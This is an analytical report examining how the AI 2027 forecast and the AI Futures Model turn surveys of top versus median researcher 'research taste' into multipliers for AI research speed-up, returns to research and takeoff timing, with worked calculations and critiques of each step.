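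A better study would ask several researchers, including a few whom their colleagues regard as stars, to propose and rank a long list of experiments. It would then run all of them, including the ones nobody favoured, and repeat the exercise often enough to separate judgment from luck. This is now practical with small models, since Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods in one project. It would be far more expensive to test whether the same people also choose well when a single experiment takes a large share of a company's compute, which is the situation to which the forecasts apply the ratio.

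## How does AI 2027 turn the ratio into a research speed-up?

AI 2027's takeoff forecast uses a progress multiplier for each milestone. The multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder (SC) is based on guesses about faster coding and less wasted compute, not on the survey of eight friends. The survey is used for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), because a company of SARs has copies of the best researcher in place of median ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the SAR's multiplier by three methods, which give 417, 26 and 24, and settle on 25.

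### Building up to the SAR one change at a time

Method 2, the source of the 26, starts with today's company and changes one thing at a time until every researcher is an SAR.

In the first change, everyone works 30 times faster but the company's compute stays the same, so each researcher has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of her own working time. AI 2027 estimates the resulting slowdown from its Slack poll, in which the median AI safety researcher expected to work at 60% of her current speed with a tenth of the compute. It lowers this to 40% because research at frontier companies probably needs more compute than the respondents' own work. Extrapolating from a tenfold cut in compute to a thirtyfold one gives 22%, and 30 times 22% is a speed-up of about 7.

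AI 2027's formula for that extrapolation, $0.4^{\log 30/\log 10}$, comes to 0.26, which would make the speed-up nearly 8 (arithmetic). This discrepancy matters less than the guess of 40%. Lifland would raise the 7 to about 10 because AI systems don't need sleep, while Kokotajlo would keep it.

The second change gives the company 30 times as many workers. The extra workers can't create more compute, but they can watch experiments and stop the unpromising ones early, check designs for errors, think harder about results, and do research that needs little compute, such as theory. The authors guess that this triples progress, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.

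Next, everyone becomes as good as the company's best researcher, which the authors expect to make progress 2.5 times faster. Finally, they apply their guess that lost diversity multiplies progress by somewhere between 0.28 and 0.95 (their table has 0.25). The middle of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is about a half, so

$$7 \times 3 \times 2.5 \times 0.49 \approx 26.$$

The penalty for lost diversity cancels most of the gain from better researchers. Together they multiply progress by only about 1.2 (arithmetic), so nearly all of the SAR's advantage in Method 2 comes from speed and numbers. The penalty may also be counted twice. If the survey's respondents imagined a company of identical copies, as one of the authors' descriptions suggests, their answers already accounted for the lost diversity.

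### Why 6.25 becomes 2.5

A real company falls somewhere between the survey's all-median and all-best companies, so raising all its staff to the level of the best must speed up its progress by a factor of less than 6.25. AI 2027 estimates that the gain is half of the full speed-up on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5. This means that today's staff make progress 2.5 times as fast as an all-median company would, and an all-best company would be 2.5 times as fast as today's company.

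AI 2027 doesn't argue for "half", and other answers are defensible. Suppose a company's progress is the average of its researchers' contributions. If those contributions are lognormal and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile is worth 6.25 median ones, the average researcher is worth only about 1.2 median ones. Replacing everyone with researchers at the 99.9th percentile would then speed the company up about 5.2 times instead of 2.5 (arithmetic).

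But top researchers also choose projects for other people. If a few of them already decide how the company uses most of its compute, their judgment affects nearly every experiment, and the company gains less from giving everyone else the same judgment. In that case the right factor could be well below 2.5. Taking the square root is a reasonable compromise between these two possibilities, but it is a guess about how companies work, and a survey about individual ability can't show whether it is right.

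### The interviews behind Method 3

Method 3 starts with interviews from March 2024, which Forethought published a year later. The interviews were about a hypothetical company with 30 AI copies of every employee. The copies would be faster than the originals but otherwise exactly as capable. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on separate, additional compute.

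The interviewer made the question about the overall pace of progress more concrete by asking how long the company would need to make advances that would otherwise take 3, 10 or 30 years. Not everyone answered for those exact periods.

| Researcher | Normal time → time with the AI copies | Implied speed-up (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years → 2; 10 years → 4 or 5; 30 years → 10 | 1.5, rising to 3 |
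| 2 | 5 years → 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years → 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years → 0.3; 10 years → 3 or 4 | 10, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years → 1; 10 years → 1 or 2 | 3, rising to between 5 and 10 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland report a geometric mean of about 5, which holds for both the shortest period each person considered and the period closest to ten years. Without the third researcher, the figure for the shortest periods drops to 3.5 (arithmetic).

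The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would grow or fade. One expected diminishing returns once the company ran out of easy advances, unless it also got more compute. Another expected a shift as large as the invention of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) within three to ten years. This researcher thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to that shift. Forethought found its interviewees through professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

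AI 2027 first doubles the 5, because the interviews were about AI progress as a whole, while the multiplier covers only software. About half of current progress comes from growing training compute, which the AI workers in this scenario don't speed up. If that half continues at its normal pace, software has to improve 9 times as fast for progress as a whole to be 5 times as fast, so doubling is about right. AI 2027 then multiplies by 2.5, because the imaginary copies were no better than the original employees. The result is 24, with a 90% range of 5 to 112.

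### How far the methods agree

AI 2027 says that Methods 2 and 3 "surprisingly converged", and it bases its forecast of 25 on both. The agreement can't support the survey's ratio, because both methods use the same factor of 2.5. If the correct factor were 5, both results would double and still agree.

Methods 2 and 3 also give different results for the part they estimate separately, which is the gain in software progress from copying today's researchers 30 times and speeding them up 30-fold. Method 2 gives a gain of 7 × 3, or 21, while the interviews in Method 3 give 5 × 2, or 10. The final results match only because Method 2 includes the penalty for lost diversity and Method 3 leaves it out.

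Method 3 should include the penalty for lost diversity as well. The interviewees imagined copies of every employee, which would preserve the company's mix of people, while a company of SARs would lose it. With the same penalty, Method 3 gives about 12 instead of 24. The penalty should arguably be smaller, since the definition of an SAR requires enough diversity of expertise to match top researchers with different skills. But that would apply to both methods, and removing the penalty would raise Method 2's result to about 52. If both methods include the same penalty, or neither does, their results differ by a factor of about two. That is fairly good agreement for such rough estimates, but less than the published figures suggest.

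Method 1 gives a much higher number, 417, with a 90% range of 130 to 1,900. It multiplies the SC's multiplier of 5 by seven further guesses, such as 1.5 to 3 for catching bugs and stopping experiments early, and 2 to 8 for the better taste that comes from having many more workers think about what to try. AI 2027 sets the result aside because it "feels too high".

The large difference has little to do with the ratio between top and median researchers. Method 1 guesses that better workers improve taste by a factor of 1.5 to 5. The geometric mean of that range is about 2.7, close to the 2.5 in the other methods. A more likely cause is that the separate gains overlap. For example, a company that has already removed the bugs from an experiment saves less by stopping faulty runs early. The interviewees' estimates of the separate gains also multiplied to more than their direct estimates of the total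 gain.

There was a reason to distrust Method 1, but AI 2027 had used the same kind of breakdown for the SC, where the result was a more plausible 5.8. Weighting all three methods equally on a logarithmic scale would have produced a multiplier of about 64 (arithmetic).

### From 25 to 250

For the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), AI 2027 uses the survey more directly. A SIAR is two median-to-best jumps above the best human. AI 2027 counts each jump as a factor of 3.25, the survey's ratio for research taste alone. Two jumps multiply to 10.6, which it rounds to 10, and this raises the research speed-up from 25 to 250.

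AI 2027 doesn't take a square root this time. Every worker in a company of superhuman AI researchers (SARs) is already as good as the best human, so there is no mix of abilities to allow for and the company gets the full benefit of each jump.

AI 2027 switches from 6.25 to 3.25 because a company with superhuman researchers may be "strongly bottlenecked on non-engineering tasks". Once the company has plenty of coding capacity, only choosing better experiments speeds up research further, as in the six-person lab.

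That argument applies to the SAR too. In both Method 2 and Method 3, AI 2027 adds the benefit of better researchers after already giving the company 900 times as much labour. Engineering is no longer scarce at that point, so AI 2027 should arguably have used the square root of 3.25, which is 1.8. The SAR's multiplier would then be about 18 instead of 25, and the SIAR's would be about 180.

AI 2027 defines the SIAR's lead by the value of its labour, before accounting for any compute bottlenecks, whereas the survey asked about research progress. Using 3.25 for both assumes that a researcher whose taste is 3.25 times as valuable makes the company's research 3.25 times as fast. This is plausible if taste multiplies the value of every experiment.

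### From 250 to 2,000

In AI 2027, artificial superintelligence (ASI) must exceed the best human professional at every cognitive task, by twice that person's lead over the median professional. This median is taken across the whole field, so it is lower than the median at a leading company. For AI research, AI 2027 guesses that the field's median professional is only slightly better than the worst researcher at a leading company.

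Suppose the company's worst researcher is as far below its median as its best researcher is above it. If that distance is one jump, the best researcher is nearly two jumps above the field's median, and ASI must be nearly four jumps above the best human. A SIAR is already two jumps above the best human, so the remaining distance is a little less than the distance from SAR to SIAR. AI 2027 adds half of that distance again for learning to do everything besides AI research, bringing the total to 1.25 times the distance from SAR to SIAR.

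Since the move from SAR to SIAR multiplied progress by 10, a move 1.25 times as long should multiply it by $10^{1.25}$, or about 18. AI 2027 cuts this to 8 to allow for an expected fall in the returns to research effort, which raises the total multiplier from 250 to 2,000. It doesn't explain why it uses 8 instead of 5 or 12. It's also unclear why the extra half for other tasks should count here, since superhuman skill at law or medicine might do little for AI research.

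*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* considers the model useful but criticizes it for depending on "many non-redundant leaps of intuition", meaning guesses that the forecasters couldn't check by estimating the same quantity another way. Its example is their estimate of the time from SIAR to ASI, which relies on the same counting of jumps. Three estimates support the SAR's multiplier, but only one supports each of the multipliers of 250 and 2,000.

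### What the ratio implies about returns to research

AI 2027 also uses the gap between median and top researchers to work out r, which in its model is the number of times the value of AI research labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, progress accelerates even on fixed hardware.

They measure effort in years of human-only research at the 2025 pace. By their estimate, the company will have accumulated about 10 such years when it first automates the median researcher, and humans alone would need about 5 more to reach an SAR. Going from 10 years to 15 is about 0.6 doublings of effort. Over the same stretch, they say, the progress multiplier rises about 5-fold, which is 2.3 doublings. Dividing one by the other gives

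$$r = \frac{\log_2 5}{\log_2 (15/10)} \approx \frac{2.32}{0.58} \approx 4.$$

AI 2027 attributes the 5 to its survey, although neither of the survey's median answers was 5. Using 6.25 would give an r of about 4.5, and using 3.25 would give about 2.9 (this report's calculation). The guess about how much longer humans would need matters at least as much. If they needed 10 more years instead of 5, effort would double exactly once and r would be 2.3, as AI 2027 calculates.

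*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that r in the AI 2027 model was "crudely estimated", and gives it as 2.77 at one point in the model and 1.56 at another. Calculating r from the published forecasts for the later milestones gives almost the same numbers. Between SAR and SIAR, the multiplier rises 10-fold while effort grows from 15 years to 34, so r is about 2.8. Between SIAR and ASI, the multiplier rises 8-fold while effort grows from 34 years to 129, so r is 1.56.

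The drop from 4 to 2.8 comes from the switch between ratios, not from a forecast that research gets harder. AI 2027 assumes that each median-to-best jump takes the same number of effort doublings, but it counts a jump as a 5-fold gain below the SAR and a 3.25-fold gain above it.

### Where the ratio cancels out

The ratio does not affect another important input, the time humans alone would need to get from SAR to SIAR. If the median-to-best jump takes a certain number of doublings of effort, two jumps of that size take twice as many, however large each jump is.

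To see this in symbols, let $y$ be the number of human-only years between the automated median researcher and the SAR. The first jump raises total effort from 10 years to $10+y$. The next two jumps must each raise it by the same proportion, so the time they take is

$$T = (10+y)\left(\frac{10+y}{10}\right)^2 - (10+y).$$

With $y = 5$, this gives 18.75 years, which rounds to the published median of 19. Q doesn't appear in the formula, so a forecaster who thought the best researcher was worth 100 median ones would get the same result. This is because she would also have to conclude that 5 years of research could produce a 100-fold improvement.

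The result instead depends heavily on $y$, the number of human-only years. The 80% range for $y$ is 1 to 25 years. Putting those two values into the formula gives 2.3 and 394 years, close to the published range of 2.3 to 380. In an August 2026 interview with AXRP, Lifland called the human-only years probably the biggest weakness of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. He said Kokotajlo had some ideas about the early steps and extrapolated roughly from them to the later ones.

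### From multipliers to dates

The ratio does affect the calendar, because the company works through those 19 years at a speed set by the multipliers. In the simulation, the multiplier rises exponentially from 25 at the SAR to 250 at the SIAR. If it rises steadily with the share of the work completed, the time needed is

$$\frac{19}{25} \times \frac{1 - 25/250}{\ln (250/25)} \approx 0.30 \text{ years},$$

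which matches the published median. The same calculation for the step from SIAR to ASI turns 95 human-only years into 0.16 years, or about two months, and this also matches. With a constant multiplier of 25, the 19 years would take about nine months.

The starting multiplier of 25 affects the forecast date more than the final one of 250, because most of the calendar time passes near the start, when progress is slower. Doubling only the SIAR's multiplier would shorten the step from 0.30 years to 0.24, while doubling both multipliers would halve it (arithmetic). The questionable choices behind the 25 therefore matter more than those behind the 250.

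The published date ranges don't reflect doubts about either figure. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they had no time to model uncertainty about the multipliers, so every run of the simulation uses 25, 250 and 2,000. Their 80% range for the arrival of a SIAR, from May 2027 to 2034, therefore doesn't account for their own 90% range of 8 to 139 for the SAR's multiplier in Method 2. Including that uncertainty would widen the date range.

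A small outside check suggests that the multipliers may be too high. The authors asked professional forecasters from a company called FutureSearch about the same steps, and three of them answered for the step from SAR to SIAR. Their combined forecast was 11.5 years for humans alone, compared with the authors' 19, and one year of calendar time, compared with the authors' 0.3. Dividing 11.5 years by one year implies an average multiplier of about 12, compared with about 63 for the authors' medians (arithmetic). Three forecasters are too few to settle the question, and dividing combined answers to two separate questions is crude, but they evidently expected AI researchers to speed up progress much less than the authors did.

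Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote in a December 2025 disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, which is true of nearly every step described here. The AI Futures Model, which has since replaced this one, allows compute to grow and treats coding and research taste separately. It estimates how quickly AI systems move through the human range of taste and how much further software progress that taste produces, rather than how many years humans would need between milestones.

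## How does the AI Futures Model measure research taste in standard deviations?

The AI Futures Model places human and AI researchers on a single scale of research taste, measured in standard deviations (SDs) from the median human researcher. A forecaster chooses how fast AI moves along the scale. In this model, the top-to-median ratio, Q, compares the value of the experiments that researchers choose. It determines how much that value rises with each SD, and its default is 3.70.

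### The human scale

On the model's lognormal curve, a researcher $s$ SDs above the median has a taste of

$$T = Q^{s/3.09},$$

where the median researcher counts as 1 and the top one is 3.09 SDs higher. With Q at 3.70, a researcher at the 90th percentile has a taste of about 1.72 (arithmetic).

A footnote in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how to place an AI on this scale. The forecaster imagines an endless supply of researchers from the process that produced the company's staff, for instance by drawing the same staff from many parallel Earths. An AI better than 97.7% of them is 2 SDs above the median. This gives only the AI's rank, and converting that rank into a value requires Q.

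The survey of 12 people weakly supports the lognormal shape. In his reply beneath *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Eli Lifland divides the rise in taste per SD between the 90th percentile and the top by the rise per SD between the median and the top. This ratio is 1 on a lognormal curve. The survey's median ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if she is the best of 100, though a moderate departure from lognormal could easily go undetected with only 12 answers.

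### How AI moves along the scale

The model measures AI capability mainly by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company doubles its software efficiency, its effective compute doubles even with the same number of chips.

Each doubling of effective compute adds a fixed number of SDs to an AI's taste. This number is the taste slope, written here as $k$. If $E$ is effective compute and $E_{AC}$ is the level at which AI becomes an Automated Coder (AC), the AI's position is

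$$s_{AI} = s_{AC} + k \log_2\left(\frac{E}{E_{AC}}\right),$$

where $s_{AC}$ is the position of an AC. The same formula as for humans then converts SDs into value. Equal steps in SDs multiply taste by equal factors, so AI taste grows as a power of effective compute.

The model's median settings imply that an AI's research taste improves by about 0.41 SDs with each doubling of effective compute, a rate calculated from figures derived below. At that rate, an AI with the taste of a median researcher would need about 7.6 doublings, or a roughly 200-fold increase in effective compute, to match the best researcher in a thousand.

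Forecasters also have to choose $s_{AC}$, the taste of an AI that has just automated coding. In a footnote to the December post, Kokotajlo checks his settings at the point where AI makes coding about ten times faster, which his settings put in May 2030. They give the AI at that point the same taste as the median researcher at an AI company, which he says "sounds about right". He is relying on intuition, since nobody has measured the taste of such a system.

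To count as a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), an AI must match the top human's research taste while using 1% of the company's compute. The AI Futures Project gives an AC a larger budget of 5% for coding because human staff currently spend more labour on coding than on devising and choosing experiments.

Tying taste to effective compute alone is a simplification. Human researchers seem to acquire taste partly by running experiments and seeing the results, and some of what they learn goes out of date as the field changes. An AI might therefore improve faster than the formula implies if it runs far more experiments than any human, or more slowly if research methods change quickly.

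### Averaging across the company

The developers assume that AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, while researchers with better taste keep their jobs. The company's taste is the mean across everyone choosing experiments, human or AI.

For a company with no AI researchers, the mean is slightly above the median, because a lognormal curve has a long upper tail. One SD corresponds to $\sigma = \ln(3.70)/3.09 \approx 0.423$ on a natural-log scale, and the mean of a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 is

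$$e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx 1.09.$$

The table shows what happens as AI improves, assuming it replaces each researcher it surpasses. All the figures are calculated from the model's default ratio.

| AI's position on the human scale | AI's taste | Company's mean taste | Gain over an all-human company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD below the median | 0.65 | 1.11 | 2% |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.23 | 12% |
| 1 SD above | 1.53 | 1.59 | 46% |
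| 2 SDs above | 2.33 | 2.34 | 114% |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.70 | 3.70 | 238% |

An AI with the median researcher's taste replaces half the staff but raises the company's taste by only 12%, because the people it replaces were contributing less than average. From there, a further 1% improvement in the AI's taste raises the company's by only about 0.41%. Once the AI has surpassed nearly everyone, the two rise at about the same percentage rate. Better taste therefore adds little to the model's speed-up at first and much more near the top of the human range.

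In the last row, raising everyone to the top level multiplies taste by 3.70/1.09, or about 3.4. AI 2027's square-root rule would have given $\sqrt{3.70}$, or about 1.9. The new way of averaging today's staff therefore makes the arrival of an SAR more valuable than the old rule would, even though the AI Futures Model predicts a slower takeoff overall.

### Whether top researchers count for more than their share

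Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the mean probably understates what top researchers contribute. In a comment on the December post, he argues that the best 0.3% of researchers must add more than 0.3% × 3.7 to a lab's overall taste, because they can set research directions for others.

On the model's curve, the top 1% of researchers account for less than 3% of the company's total taste (arithmetic). That would be about right if all researchers chose their experiments independently and had equal shares of the compute. But a research director who commits a third of the company's chips to one project decides far more than an equal share of the experiments, and hundreds of other researchers will spend the year working out the project's details.

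If the top 1% directed half of the company's experiment compute and everyone else divided up the rest, the company's taste today would be about 2.1 instead of 1.09. Making everyone a top researcher would then multiply it by about 1.8 instead of 3.4 (arithmetic). AI 2027's factor of 1.9 corresponds to the top 1% directing about 42% of the compute. That share seems plausible for a company with a few influential research leaders, so the older rule may describe such a company better than the mean does.

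Lifland largely accepts the objection in his reply. He says the team intended to make the smallest fix, replacing the mean with another way of combining people's taste, but ran out of time. A more faithful version would have to track an experiment budget for each human and AI, which he expects to be complicated.

He says the model also leaves out complementarity between human and AI taste. An AI with ordinary taste might draft a hundred proposals for an outstanding researcher to choose from, which would help the company before the AI's taste surpassed that of any important researcher. Including this effect would make some of the gains arrive earlier. Giving top researchers more weight would delay gains, because an AI would have to surpass the people who direct the research before it improved most of the company's choices.

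Kwa's objection mainly concerns the period before AI matches the best human. The rate of software progress in 2024 is a separate input to the model, so assigning today's staff a higher taste leaves less room for AI to improve on them but does not make present research any faster. After AI has replaced every human researcher, the company's taste is the AI's taste, however the forecaster averages. The condition for acceleration derived below applies to that later period, so the objection does not affect it.

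### From taste to software progress

The company's research effort, $R$, is its taste multiplied by its experiment throughput:

$$R = T \times X.$$

Throughput, $X$, depends on experiment compute $C$ and coding labour $L$:

$$X = \left[\alpha \left(C^{0.65}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\left(L^{0.5}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho \approx -0.155.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on compute. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns. For example, ten times as much coding labour counts as only about 3.2 times as much, because coders working in parallel get in each other's way. The negative $\rho$ means compute and labour are complements.

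If coding labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed, the labour term shrinks to zero and throughput approaches a ceiling. The developers are very unsure how high the ceiling is. Their 90% range for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2.0 to 201.

Taste has no such ceiling in this part of the model. It multiplies throughput, so doubling taste doubles research effort however scarce compute is. The forecast therefore depends on which skills a forecaster counts as taste. Kwa suggests that a superhuman researcher might learn to run each experiment with less compute, but he isn't sure whether that would differ from having better taste. The ceiling would limit the gains from this skill if it counted as coding labour, but not if it counted as taste.

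Research effort then raises software efficiency, $S$. The model uses an equation associated with the economist Charles Jones, who studied how ideas become harder to find:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta} R.$$

Dividing both sides by $S$ shows that software efficiency grows at a rate of $S^{-\beta}R$. If $\beta$ were zero, constant effort would produce constant percentage growth. With a positive $\beta$, effort has to rise by a factor of $2^{\beta}$ each time software efficiency doubles to keep growth steady.

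Better software also raises effective compute, which improves AI research taste and so increases research effort. This feedback loop speeds up if taste improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of improving software further, and slows down if it doesn't.

### The condition for acceleration

The developers isolate the effect of taste by holding compute and coding constant at a company whose AI has already replaced its human researchers. They also ignore the limits of intelligence, which they say usually slow the takeoff to superintelligence only a little.

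With training compute fixed, effective compute doubles whenever software efficiency does. Let $m$ be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Taste is then proportional to $S^m$, and since throughput is constant, research effort is too. The growth rate of software efficiency becomes

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{m-\beta}.$$

Growth speeds up if $m$ is greater than $\beta$ and slows down if $m$ is smaller. The developers call the accelerating case a taste-only singularity.

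The December post expresses the same result through $b$, the length of each doubling of AI R&D uplift relative to the one before. With throughput fixed, uplift doubles when taste doubles. Taste doubles after $1/m$ doublings of software efficiency, which multiply $S$ by $2^{1/m}$. Over that stretch the growth rate changes by a factor of $(2^{1/m})^{m-\beta}$, and the time for the next doubling changes by the inverse:

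$$b = \left(2^{1/m}\right)^{\beta-m} = 2^{\beta/m-1}.$$

A footnote from the AI Futures Project gives the median value as 2^((0.315/0.248)−1), or about 1.21. This has the same form as this equation, with $\beta = 0.315$ and $m = 0.248$. The post concludes that each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved, which confirms that $\beta$ is the larger of the two numbers.

With these values, each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress about 24% harder and improves the AI's taste by about 19% (arithmetic). Because taste doesn't quite keep up, software growth slows by about 4.5% with each doubling. Taste doubles after about four of these doublings, and by then progress has slowed enough that the next doubling of uplift takes 20% longer.

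Suppose the first doubling of uplift takes six months. The next two would take about 7 and 9 months, for a total of 22 months. With the $b$ of 0.7 that the developers attribute to AI 2027, the next two doublings would take about 4 and 3 months, so all three would take 13 months. If $b$ stayed at 0.7, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, although physical limits would stop the process first.

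Under this formula, $b$ can't fall below 0.5 in the AI Futures Model, because $\beta/m$ stays above zero however fast taste improves, which keeps the exponent above −1. The developers call this a limitation but note that takeoffs can still be very fast. With $b$ at 0.5, the infinite series of doublings would take only twice as long as the first one.

A $b$ above 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff either. In the full model, the company keeps adding compute to train more capable AI and run more experiments, and coding automation also contributes. The taste-only condition holds in 38% of the developers' simulations, meaning that in those simulations AI research could accelerate without added compute or coding automation.

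### Where Q enters

The taste slope adds $k$ SDs per doubling of effective compute, and each SD multiplies taste by $Q^{1/3.09}$. One doubling of effective compute therefore multiplies taste by $Q^{k/3.09}$. This must equal $2^m$, so

$$m = \frac{k \log_2 Q}{3.09}.$$

For a Q of 3.70, $\log_2 Q$ is 1.89, and an $m$ of 0.248 implies a slope of 0.406 SDs per doubling, which is rounded to 0.41 above.

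The taste-only condition depends on Q and the slope only through the product of log Q and the slope. A forecaster who thinks top researchers are far better than median ones, but that AI climbs through the human range slowly, can get the same $m$ as one who thinks the gap is smaller and the climb faster. Squaring Q has the same effect as doubling the slope. Changing the ratio from AI 2027's 3.25 to 3.70 raises $m$ by only 11%.

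The equation also gives a value for $r$, AI 2027's measure of the returns to research. In the AI Futures Model, taste doubles $m/\beta$ times for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so $r$ is 0.248/0.315, or about 0.79. AI 2027 used values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different stages, and its formula for $b$, $2^{1/r-1}$, is the same equation in different symbols.

The developers say their $r$ is lower than AI 2027's mainly because they expect AI taste to improve more slowly. To reproduce AI 2027's values of $r$ with a $\beta$ of 0.315 and a Q of 3.25, AI taste would have to rise by 0.9 to 1.6 SDs per doubling of effective compute. This is roughly two to four times the slope in the new model, which supports their explanation. The lower $r$ doesn't come from pessimism about software research, since the developers describe their estimate of $\beta$ as fairly aggressive. It implies that doubling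 cumulative research effort eventually multiplies software efficiency by about nine.

### The evidence for the taste slope

The developers estimated the slope from historical data on how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on a variety of metrics. In an invented example, AI systems first match the median human on an exam, then match the 99.9th percentile after effective compute has grown 1,000-fold. They gain 3.09 SDs in about ten doublings, so the slope is about 0.31 SDs per doubling. At the model's median slope, the same gain would take a 200-fold increase in effective compute.

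This method uses observed results, unlike a survey about hypothetical companies, but forecasters who use it must assume that taste will improve at about the same rate as the skills in the data. Taste could well improve more slowly, because AI developers can train directly on tasks with quick and reliable scoring, such as games, exams and short programming problems. A choice of research direction may take months to evaluate, and even then the result may depend on luck or on how well somebody ran the experiment.

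The choice of human population could bias the estimate the other way. Researchers at a leading AI company have been through many rounds of selection, so they probably differ less from each other in most skills than the general public does. If the historical metrics compared AI with broad groups of people, an SD in those data is a larger difference in ability than an SD among frontier researchers. AI might then need less additional compute to improve by one SD among these researchers than the history suggests.

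Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separately estimates in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises AI ability by about 1.2 SDs relative to the people in a given profession. This is close to the AI Futures Model's slope, which works out to about 1.35 SDs. With the lower figure and the same Q, each doubling of uplift would take about 35% longer than the last, rather than 20% longer (arithmetic).

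The two estimates measure slightly different things. In Redwood's calculation, the tenfold increase also provides three times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast. A company that used the whole increase to improve quality might gain more than 1.2 SDs. Redwood also attaches "huge error bars" to its figure and describes it as probably a little above 1 SD, so the agreement supports only the rough size of the slope.

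Kwa says that somebody "really needs to do experiments" on research taste, and that such experiments are now possible. Another commenter replied that some already exist, including studies that compare AI-generated research ideas with human ones. The commenter thought that AI models about a year old at the time already had roughly the taste of a PhD student at a top institution, at least in machine learning. But on the later TASTE benchmark, only one AI model beat chance. These results conflict on where AI stands on the scale today. To measure the slope, researchers would need to give several generations of models the same test, along with enough human researchers to establish how large one SD is.

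### The 2026 revision

The developers brought their forecasts forward in April 2026, but none of the reasons they gave involved research taste. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) lists four changes, all concerning METR's time horizon, which is the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, measured by the time they take a skilled human. The developers adopted a new version of METR's measurements and added results from newer models. Kokotajlo and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Finally, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AC needs from three years to one year.

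These changes moved Kokotajlo's median date for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for an AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about 1.5 years earlier, so the forecast time between the two milestones barely changed, as one would expect if the taste parameters stayed the same.

The revision still moved up the model's predicted date for AI with good taste. The formula for AI taste starts from the taste of an AC, so when an AC requires less effective compute, every higher level of taste does too. That would be reasonable if coding and taste are closely related. Kwa suggests they may be two ends of a continuous range from small tasks to large ones, and the developers already assume that the parameters for how fast the two improve are correlated. But if taste depends on something that coding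 benchmarks don't test, faster progress in coding is a poor reason to expect good taste sooner.

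## Can the ratio be extended beyond the best human?

The surveys behind the top-to-median ratio (Q) compare people with each other, but forecasters also use the ratio for AI systems that no person could match. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is three times as far above the median as the best human is, which puts it about 9.3 standard deviations (SDs) up in the AI Futures Model. If the lognormal curve continues that far, the experiments a SIAR chooses are worth

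$$3.70^3 \approx 51$$

times as much as a median researcher's, and nearly 14 times as much as the best human's. With AI 2027's ratio of 3.25, the figures are about 34 and 11.

In his comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kwa rounds the distance to 9 SDs and the value to 50. He says he has "no idea" whether someone that far above the median could find research ideas 50 times better.

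Nobody could settle this by looking for such a person, because on a bell curve only about one researcher in 10^20 would be at least 9.3 SDs above the median (arithmetic). Finding one would take more than ten billion planets with Earth's population, with every inhabitant working as a frontier AI researcher.

Kokotajlo and Lifland say that a researcher with ten times better taste needs a tenth of the experimental resources to make the same algorithmic progress. By that measure, a SIAR would make as much progress with 20 experiments as median researchers make with 1,000.

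### AI 2027's case for headroom

Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is far more room above the best human than a SIAR needs. They guess that an AI at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times better than the best human at selecting experiments. That is nearly six median-to-best jumps of 3.25x each, while a SIAR needs only two.

They first observe that returns don't seem to diminish sharply near the top of the human range. They guess that median researchers at frontier companies have at least 3 times and possibly 10 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and that the best are another 3 times better. If frontier companies employ the top 1% of the world's AI researchers, taste rises by a factor of 1.5 to 2.4 per SD between the worldwide median and the frontier median, and by a factor of 2.0 per SD between the frontier median and the best frontier researcher in a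 thousand (arithmetic). These numbers show no clear flattening, but the lower range is based on the authors' own guess and the upper range on eight survey answers.

They also argue that it would be a coincidence if the limit on research taste fell exactly at the best human measured so far. That seems right for many skills. As they point out elsewhere, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the top chess programs. But plenty of people already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no computer can beat them. Choosing experiments is more like chess if a better thinker can predict the results, and more like noughts and crosses if even an ideal thinker has to run the experiment to find out. It is probably a mixture of the two, but nobody has measured the proportions.

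Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the headroom by analogy with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that says to expect something to last about as long again as it has already existed. They suggest that the best possible human could be as far above today's top researchers as those researchers are above their ordinary peers, but they call this "highly speculative".

The rule works for durations because we usually come across a thing at an arbitrary point in its life, so we are as likely to find it in the first half as in the second. We have no similar reason to think that today's best researcher is at a random point between the median and the limit. The answer also depends on which median we measure from. "As far again" means 3.25 times better than today's best if we measure from the median researcher at a frontier company, and 10 to 33 times better if we measure from the median AI researcher worldwide.

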